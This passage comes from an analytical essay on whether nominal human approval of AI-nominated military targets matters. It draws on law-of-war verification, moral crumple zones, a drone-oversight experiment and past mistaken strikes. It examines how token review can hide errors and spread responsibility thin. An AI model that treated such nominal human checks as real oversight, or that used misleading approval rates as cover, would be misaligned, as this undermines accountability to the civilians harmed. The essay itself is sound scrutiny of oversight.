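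Both sides of the argument over premise 6 can use this case. The Pentagon fought the restriction, which suggests it expected the restriction to matter. But it responded by trying to remove the rule and by adopting a policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. If it had wanted to drop human approval, it would probably have dealt with the supplier's objection the same way instead of using AI more narrowly.

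### Whether approval is a legal defence

The law of war requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is neither a civilian nor a civilian object. An officer who approves a target without looking at the evidence has not verified it, so the force has met this duty only if somebody else checked well enough.

How much checking is feasible depends on the situation. A brief look can be lawful when a launcher is about to fire, but lack of time is a weak excuse for bombing a home or other building that will still be there the next day.

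An armed force might argue that it could not study each of the 1,000 targets it had to strike in a day. That volume was partly its own choice, although the law gives some weight to military needs such as surprise. Suppose 400 of the targets are buildings whose records are more than ten years old. Spending half an hour checking recent images of each building would take 200 hours, or ten hours for 20 analysts. A force that could spare 20 analysts would struggle to argue that these checks were impossible. The UN mission on Iran found that the United States had not taken every feasible step before the strike on Minab, and its finding did not depend on whether a person had approved the strike.

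A nominal approval can even count against the force. A log showing that an officer spent 20 seconds on a fixed target such as a house is evidence that the officer had time to check it properly and did not. Without the approval step, the commander who activated the system would still have had to verify the target or limit the system to targets whose status was clear in advance. That duty would have been harder to meet for ambiguous targets without the officer.

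In practice, approvals can help a force when investigators decide whether a mistake was reasonable. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told CNN that investigators looking into Minab would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output used. A commander who knew that the machine was wrong 10 per cent of the time would have to explain why he didn't check further, but one who had been told that it was 98 per cent accurate, because officers approved 98 per cent of its nominations, would have a better excuse. The misleading score described in the previous section can thus provide legal cover, even though the officers whose approvals produced it checked almost nothing. Whether any individual could be prosecuted is a separate matter that depends on what that person knew and intended.

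### Whether a token approval is a decision to kill

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, who sponsored some of the Senate provisions, said that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". Her demand resembles Robert Sparrow's view that a person must acknowledge the enemy's humanity before killing him. Token approval puts a person in the chain but gives her almost no occasion to use her conscience.

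An officer who listens to a man's voice for a few seconds and approves the strike could have refused, so in one sense she decided that he should die. But she did not weigh any reasons for killing him in particular. The people who set the score at which a man became a target weighed reasons about thousands of men at once, perhaps weeks earlier.

An attentive officer can weigh the reasons for a strike and still be wrong about who the target is. Suppose she spends an hour on the file of a man identified as a militant, who is really a baker who bought a militant's old phone. She refuses to bomb his house while his children are in it and approves a strike on his car instead. She took the decision as seriously as Sparrow could ask, but she weighed the man's life as if he were the militant. Her approval was nominal for this kind of error, because the file would have looked the same whether or not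 the identification was correct.

The demand is also hard to reconcile with accepting ordinary artillery. Gunners fire at coordinates without considering each soldier there, and few people think that this alone makes shelling an enemy trench wrong. If a decision about a group is enough, a commander who activates an autonomous weapon against a defined enemy force may have made one. A defender can reply that an artillery commander judges a situation that exists now, whereas an autonomous weapon may attack hours later in circumstances nobody foresaw. That is a reason to have a human look at the target just before the strike, but not to have one approve it without looking.

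On this view a token approval is about as bad as no approval, since neither involves considering the victim. It would be worse if it let everyone else avoid deciding whether he should be killed. The commander can assume that the officer will decide, while the officer assumes that the machine already has. A commander who activated an autonomous weapon would know that no one would review the decision after him, and might think harder about it. This is premise 2 applied to conscience instead of accuracy, and it is just as unmeasured. Telling a dead man's family that a person decided to kill him, when nobody had thought about him, is a further wrong that would end if the approval were removed.

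### Would strict rules replace the approval step?

Autonomous weapons provide a rough test of premise 6. They have no approval step to provide cover, so if the lack of one led to strict rules, such rules should exist by now. Diplomats have discussed these weapons for more than a decade, and in October 2026 a resolution calling for negotiations won the support of 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee. The Geneva conference a month later still ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

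US policy has moved in the same direction. On 30 September, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer to build and supply autonomous systems across the military, The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A department creating such a command would be unlikely to limit its use of AI if a nominal human check were removed.

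Critics can answer that autonomous weapons get more scrutiny than decision support. Autonomous weapons are subject to senior review, a UN expert group discusses them, and campaigners want them banned, while software that has a human sign off on each strike has had comparatively little attention. On this view, the approval step has kept decision support out of a debate that might eventually produce rules. The claim about attention is plausible, but ten years of it have so far produced only modest restrictions on autonomous weapons.

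The premise does not have to be certain, because a check that stops almost nothing is easy to improve on. Suppose, for illustration, that a force has 100 wrong nominations, and that removing the approval step might lead to stricter safeguards that cut them to 50. If it did not, the force would either carry on as before or, without the delay, strike 20 per cent more targets with the same share of errors. The table shows how likely the stricter safeguards would have to be for removal to reduce the expected number of wrong strikes.

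| Wrong nominations the officer stops | If the force would otherwise carry on as before | If it would otherwise strike 20% more targets |
|---|---|---|
| 4 in 100 | more than 8% | more than 34% |
| 20 in 100 | more than 40% | more than 57% |

If the check is a pure formality and the number of strikes stays constant, the critic needs only an 8 per cent chance of stricter safeguards, which is a weak version of premise 6. The case is much harder to make if the officer catches a fifth of the errors, as people in the experiments did, or if removing her would speed up the strikes. Recent policy in the United States makes faster strikes the more likely result there. The answer could differ in a country with a strong domestic rule against machines that kill without approval.

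Removing the officer is also an indirect way to get better rules. The data protection authorities kept the person and changed what counted as involvement. The Pentagon could do the same by granting the semi-autonomous exemption only to weapons whose operators had stopped a set share of planted errors in realistic tests. Somebody would have to run those tests and enforce the result. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach those principles was authorised in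 2023 to hire ten people and had filled three of the posts by February 2026.

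## Who is blamed, and who can be held responsible

After a strike kills the wrong person, the file shows which officer approved it. Defenders of the approval step count this in its favour, because somebody can answer for the death even if the check stopped no strikes. Critics say that a nominal check makes a junior officer take the blame for choices that commanders and engineers made (premise 5 of their argument). Which side is right depends partly on what it means to answer for a death.

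### Blame, explanation and liability

Blame is the judgement that somebody did wrong. Newspapers and colleagues can blame an officer for a strike, and she can blame herself, without any formal procedure and sometimes mistakenly. An officer who did nothing wrong may still have a duty to explain to investigators what she saw and why she approved the strike. An officer is legally liable when a court or a military authority can impose a penalty, from a reprimand for carelessness to prison for a war crime. A state can also owe compensation for an unlawful strike, even when no individual has committed a crime.

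Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a military commander is criminally liable if his subordinates committed crimes, he knew or should have known about them, and he failed to prevent or punish them. When officials say that commanders remain responsible for strikes that AI recommends, they usually mean it only in the broader sense that commanders are in charge.

The strongest argument from defenders of a nominal check concerns the duty to explain, because a named approver gives investigators someone to question. Whether she also deserves blame or a penalty depends on what she could have known and done.

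### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person can absorb the blame when an automated system fails, even though she had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest operator.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from an auxiliary tank that stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps that the safety system had started. Within two weeks a newspaper blamed human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made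 the accident worse, but she objects that the story left out the control room's designers, the managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, and the regulators who had neglected valve maintenance.

Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the automatic protections switched off, and a pilot pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. The plane's angle to the airflow then became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. The warning sounded again whenever a pilot began to correct the stall by lowering the nose. Airbus had started to replace sensors of this type but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilots a specified time to take over. By that standard the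 autopilot had not failed, so the crew was the only part of the system that could be said to have failed.

An approval step can divide the work so that the software only recommends targets and an officer decides. A wrong strike is then the officer's mistake by definition, however bad the recommendation was.

Elish also describes a case in which the operators were not blamed. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians could not tell that the machine had malfunctioned except when patients reported pain. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to form right after a highly publicised accident, and that they are more likely when the operator seemed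 able to prevent it.

An officer who sees only a name and a score is in much the same position as the Therac-25 technicians. Military secrecy may also protect her, because reporters can learn within days that a strike hit the wrong house but seldom learn who approved it.

The prediction has held up better where everyone could see the operator. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking down. Uber's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and running it disabled the car's own automatic braking. The police chief soon said Uber was probably not at fault. Elish was writing before the case ended. Prosecutors later found no basis for charging the company but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She could have braked, so the charge wasn't baseless, but no one else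 was charged.

In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, Longo (2026) also expects that when drone swarms are used in disaster response, blame will tend to fall on the operator nearest the system unless organisations assign responsibility explicitly. This forecast is based on a literature review, not on a study of particular accidents. Elish's work is also limited, as it covers public blame in America but not legal liability.

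### Control and knowledge

Moral responsibility for a harm usually requires that a person caused or contributed to it and understood the situation well enough to know what she was doing. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) apply these conditions to a person overseeing a drone. She is responsible for a crash only if she contributed to it and understood why the drone was crashing and how to prevent it.

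A nominal reviewer can come close to failing the causal condition. Suppose that when she refuses a target, the file goes to another officer, who approves 96 per cent of wrong targets. Her refusal would then lower the chance of a wrong strike by four percentage points. This doesn't excuse her completely, because people can share responsibility for a harm that none of them could have prevented alone. A soldier in a firing squad is responsible for the execution even though the prisoner would have died without his shot. An officer whose approval releases the weapon has likewise contributed to the strike. She would have no causal role only in a case like the button wired to nothing.

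The officer has a stronger excuse under the knowledge condition. If she sees a name and a score, she cannot tell that the man is a baker with a second-hand phone. Ignorance is a poor excuse if she had live video open and didn't look at it. She may also deserve some blame for accepting a job in which she knew 20 seconds would reveal nothing, though a conscript under orders deserves much less than a volunteer. Whoever set the time at 20 seconds could have known this too and had more power to change it.

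| Approver | Could she have stopped the strike? | Could she have known the target was wrong? | Is it fair to blame her for the death? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses a button wired to nothing | No | No | No |
| Sees a name and a score for 20 seconds | Yes, unless another officer would approve it | No | Hardly, though perhaps for going along with the procedure |
| Has live video and doesn't look at it | Yes | Yes | Yes, for carelessness |
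| Sees families collecting food and approves to avoid a reprimand | Yes, at a cost to herself | Yes, and she did | Yes, with some allowance for the pressure |

All four approvals are nominal. Premise 5 is right about officers who could not have known that the target was wrong, but not about those who looked away or gave in, although others may share the blame with them.

### The delivery drone experiment

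Faas and colleagues tested how the number of available choices affects an overseer's sense of responsibility. They showed 274 people ten short videos from a delivery drone. In each, the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and six possible actions appeared on the screen. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of the actions selectable and greyed out the rest as unsafe.

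The right action was always available in the first nine flights, but in the last one every action led to a crash, so that every participant experienced a failure. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how responsible they, the AI and its developer were.

People with a single option felt less responsible for the crash than people with two, four or six, and felt that they had known less and contributed less to the outcome. The researchers found no significant difference among the groups with two, four or six options. The single-option group decided faster than the others, and made better decisions because the AI had left them only the right option. They rejected that option in 22 of about 700 decisions.

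For premise 5, the result suggests that outsiders may unfairly hold an overseer responsible for an outcome she does not feel she decided. If people who feel less responsible also take less care, a nominal role would make them worse at overseeing, but the experiment did not test whether they take less care.

The comparison with targeting is loose. A participant who rejected the only option could not save the drone, but an officer who refuses a strike prevents it, at least for the moment. Her choice is therefore more meaningful than that of the single-option group, and she may feel more responsible than they did. Her position is closer to theirs if refusing brings a reprimand or sends the file to a colleague.

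The participants were novices, nothing real was at stake, and the AI had been right nine times before the crash. The paper is also unclear about how responsible people held the AI. Its abstract reports no change, but its results show a difference between the one-option and six-option groups.

The most troubling result for targeting is that people given two options felt about as responsible as people given six, although the AI had already ruled out most of the possible actions. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to add "pseudo-choices" to keep overseers feeling responsible. A targeting screen that let an officer choose between two bombs for the same house might make her feel that she had decided whether the man inside should die. She would then be more willing to accept the blame, but the choice would not help her notice if he was the wrong man.

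### Who was punished after mistaken attacks

According to Premise 5, armed forces will punish the junior person nearest the weapon when an attack goes wrong. The public record only partly supports this.

In March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its two crew. The system had classified the aircraft as an enemy missile diving at the battery. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the decision to fire fell to a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training. Under Elish's argument, the lieutenant is the kind of person who would be blamed. But a British inquiry listed several causes, including the way Patriot classified threats, the rules for firing and the Tornado's own identification equipment. Ten days later another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy jet and killed its pilot.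 A Pentagon advisory panel later criticised the system's heavy automation and the Army's practice of training crews to trust the software. No public record appears to show that the United States punished anyone for either shootdown.

On 3 October 2015 a US gunship fired on a hospital run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for a government building a few hundred metres away that Taliban fighters were thought to hold. In April 2016 the Pentagon announced that it had disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures such as reprimands, removal from command and retraining. None faced criminal charges. Investigators found that some had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war, but the head of Central Command said the attack was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. The charity said the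 penalties were out of proportion to the harm.

On 29 August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Analysts had followed an aid worker's car for about eight hours and mistook his water containers for explosives. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs at first called it a "righteous strike", and the Pentagon admitted the mistake only after reporters reconstructed the man's day. The Air Force's inspector general found execution errors, confirmation bias and poor communication, but no violation of the law. In December the Pentagon said nobody would be punished.

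Blame disappeared in two of the three cases and spread up the chain of command in the third. An older case, the 1994 shootdown of two Army helicopters, fits premise 5 better. The Air Force court-martialled only Captain Jim Wang, who had supervised controllers aboard a radar plane. The court acquitted him, and his supporters called him a scapegoat.

This record is small and entirely American, and careers can suffer without any public announcement. Only the Patriot crews relied on a machine's identification of the target. In Kabul, people watched the target for hours and misidentified it, so the strike is weak evidence about hurried approvals. No armed force appears to have publicly punished an officer for approving a wrong target that an AI system had nominated, and by early December 2026 the Pentagon had not named anyone as responsible for Minab.

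The critics have therefore probably overstated how often juniors are punished. But these cases also weaken the defenders' claim that an approver keeps a person answerable. In most of them, the armed force knew exactly who had approved or fired and imposed no penalty. Identifying the person made punishment possible, but the armed force still decided whether to punish, and it had its own reasons to call the death a tragic mistake.

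### Why a wrong approval is seldom a war crime

Criminal liability depends on the person's state of mind. Heller explains in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that the International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge, while recklessness sometimes suffices under customary law. A soldier who attacks an ambulance because he honestly believes it is a tank has not committed a war crime, even if his belief was grossly negligent. The same is true of a drone operator who mistakes mourners at a funeral for fighters.

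An officer who approves a wrong target because she trusts the machine has made an honest mistake and committed no crime. Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. If the reviewers were honest, their commander therefore cannot be convicted on that basis, even if he should have known that they were approving targets blindly. Prosecutors would have to show that he had the guilty state of mind himself.

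A known error rate makes responsibility harder to assign. Suppose an officer approves 50 nominations in a day, each has a one in ten chance of being wrong, and she catches none of the errors. On average she approves five wrong targets, and the chance that all 50 are valid is about half of one per cent. Yet she can honestly say of each man that he was probably a militant. The commander sees the whole list, and if he orders strikes on 1,000 names knowing that 10 per cent are wrong, he can be practically certain that some strikes will hit the wrong people.

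Heller writes that a person who activates an autonomous weapon is criminally responsible if he knows that a war crime is virtually certain to follow. Knowing that some mistakes are statistically certain probably would not count, because commanders expect some in every large bombing campaign, and the law tolerates those that remain after all feasible precautions. A prosecutor would have a better case against a commander who skipped feasible checks and knew what would result. The prosecutor would need evidence that the commander knew the true error rate, and a misleading score of 98 per cent would help the commander deny it.

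Military discipline can punish lesser faults than criminal law can. A force can reprimand an officer for carelessness without proving intent, as the Kunduz penalties show. Michael Santoro, writing for the Modern War Institute, would apply similar degrees of responsibility to the people who design, buy and deploy the software. An engineer who followed the established protocols would bear less responsibility than one who ignored a known failure, and a procurement officer who never examined the system would bear more than one who evaluated it rigorously. This answers premise 5 because it divides responsibility according to what each person did. But it depends on armed forces being willing to apply it to contractors and senior officials, and the record so far gives little reason to expect that.

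### The case that responsibility is clearer without an approver

Some writers think that removing the approver would make it easier to see who is responsible. Heller argues that worries about accountability for autonomous weapons are exaggerated. Someone who deliberately attacks civilians with such a weapon is as guilty as if he had used a rifle, and the system will probably have some record of the order. An operator who keeps using a weapon after it has behaved unpredictably can hardly claim ignorance the next time.

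He argues that having many people involved can even help prosecutors. He imagines a weapon that mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it may not have known about the fault, but a programmer who had seen it during testing could be guilty of aiding and abetting. Prosecutors also don't need the culprit's name to charge a commander. In the case of Naser Orić, a Bosnian commander, a UN tribunal held that it is enough to show that the culprits belonged to a group under the commander's control.

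Heller admits that nobody would be criminally responsible for deaths that autonomous weapons still cause in real accidents. But the same is true when soldiers kill people through honest mistakes, so he thinks this counts against autonomous weapons only if they cause such deaths more often than soldiers do.

"More often" can refer to a share of attacks or a number of deaths. In the earlier comparison, the machine and its reviewer got a smaller share of their strikes wrong than staff working without AI, but made 36 more wrong strikes. If every wrong strike was an honest mistake, there are 36 more strikes for which nobody is guilty. Someone who cares about the relatives who will never see a trial may give the number more weight than the share.

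In *Ethics and Information Technology*, Wood (2026) defends weapons that nobody can guide or stop after launch, provided that people set tight limits in advance. He considers a weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from tractors. The person who launches it can keep it away from farmland, use it only at night when farmers are at home, restrict it to one grid square for an hour, and require several sensors to agree before it fires. If it still hits a tractor, the person who launched it took that risk knowingly. Wood compares this person to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing. The soldier cannot control each fragment but plainly made the decision to throw the grenade.

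Wood calls a weapon system "will-extending" when it carries out what a person has decided. He argues that decision support often does the opposite, because people who see the machine's recommendation first and trust it more than themselves hand over their judgement and become "meat-robots pressing buttons". By this reasoning, a nominal approver is less fit to be held responsible than a commander who launched a weapon within limits he understood.

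His comparison is uneven, though, because he assumes that armed forces act in good faith and that the people who launch the weapon know its faults. A force that met those conditions would also give its reviewers time and evidence. He grants that not every decision-support system has this effect, and he says he is not recommending fully autonomous weapons. Limits on place and time also work better for targeting tanks in a field than for targeting thousands of men spread across a city for months.

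Wood anticipates the objection that whoever sets the parameters of a decision-support system does the same thing as the person who launches an autonomous weapon. He replies that the launcher must think through the whole engagement beforehand, while people using decision support come in only after the software has produced its recommendations. This doesn't fit Lavender as Abraham's sources described it. Officers chose the threshold score before anyone listened to a target's voice, and they were as responsible for that choice as any launcher would be. They kept that responsibility despite the approval step, which made them easier to overlook.

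The second Patriot shootdown is a rough test of whether responsibility becomes clearer in practice when no human approves a launch. By Scharre's account, the crew meant only to make the launchers ready, but the system was in automatic mode and fired on its own. Attention could have gone straight to whoever had chosen that mode, yet here too there appears to be no public record of a penalty. Removing the approver may make responsibility easier to trace without leading anyone to act on it.

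### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that no one could fairly be held responsible for a killing by a sufficiently autonomous weapon, a situation called a responsibility gap. The programmers might have warned that the weapon would sometimes choose wrongly, the commander could not control its choices, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

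Heller replies that soldiers' honest mistakes leave the same gap. This works for criminal guilt but less well for the other forms of accountability. A soldier who mistook an ambulance for a tank made a judgement. He can explain what he saw, his commanders can retrain him, and he may feel bound to make amends to the families. If an autonomous weapon targets the ambulance for a reason nobody foresaw, no one made that judgement and perhaps no one can explain it. Wood's proposed limits would narrow this gap, since whoever launched the weapon could at least foresee the kinds of mistake it was likely to make.

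A nominal approver doesn't close Sparrow's responsibility gap. She did not pick the target and could not have known that the machine was wrong, so holding her responsible would be as unfair as holding the programmer responsible. Her approval makes the gap harder to see, because the file records a human decision. This argument is the strongest version of premise 5, and it doesn't depend on anyone punishing her.

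Schwarz and Renic replied to Heller in 2025, arguing that programming a weapon in advance is not the same as deciding to kill at the moment of the attack, and that the law of war assumes people who can understand what killing means. They do not address his points about criminal law, but they accuse him of comparing flawed soldiers with an idealised machine. They point out that he took one figure on how reliably software can spot weapons from a company's promotional video for a product meant for places such as shopping malls. This matters for accountability because his test depends on how often machines make mistakes that nobody answers for.

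Schwarz and Renic's reply gives a reason to want real human judgement, but not a reason to prefer a nominal check to none. They cite a report that operators in current systems approve as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds, and they call this a mechanised task in its own right.

### The approver as witness and refuser

The best remaining argument for the nominal approver is that she can serve as a witness. Much of what the public knows about the checks on Lavender's lists comes from officers who carried them out. A log could have recorded that each check took 20 seconds, but it would not have shown that the threshold dropped on days when there weren't enough targets, or what most of the mistakes were. The defenders' claim about the duty to explain holds up here even if the approver catches no mistakes.

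A fully autonomous system would also have witnesses, including its developers, the analysts who supplied its data and the officers who launched it. There would probably be fewer of them, and they would know less about particular strikes. An armed force could also employ observers with no power to approve anything, but it seems unlikely to hire people whose main role would be to testify against it.

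The approver can also refuse. Heller retells the story of British soldiers at Anzio in the Second World War who saw a German soldier so absorbed in a fine spring day that he had forgotten to take cover. They scared him away instead of shooting him. Their sergeant was angry, because the man could now tell his friends where the trenches were. Heller uses the story to show that mercy can lead to deaths later. But a programmed weapon would have scared the man away only if somebody had thought of doing so beforehand.

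A nominal approver has the same power to refuse but seldom a reason to use it, because she only hears a voice for a few seconds or reads a score, whereas the soldiers at Anzio could see the man. Her power matters more when the wrong is obvious, such as an order to bomb a crowded hospital, or when reviewers act together. In 2014, 43 reservists from Israel's Unit 8200 publicly refused to take part in surveillance of Palestinians in the occupied territories. The surveillance continued, but the public learned about it through their refusal. A targeting system that needs hundreds of approvers gives more people the chance to refuse publicly than one that a single commander switches on.

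An officer who approves targets and expects to be charged for mistakes has good reason not to testify about them. After the 1994 helicopter shootdown, the Air Force gave the lead pilot immunity in return for his testimony. A force that wanted its approvers as witnesses could promise in advance not to punish honest mistakes. This would not weaken the criminal law, which would rarely apply to such mistakes anyway. The force would then have to hold someone else responsible, starting with whoever decided how long each approval should take.
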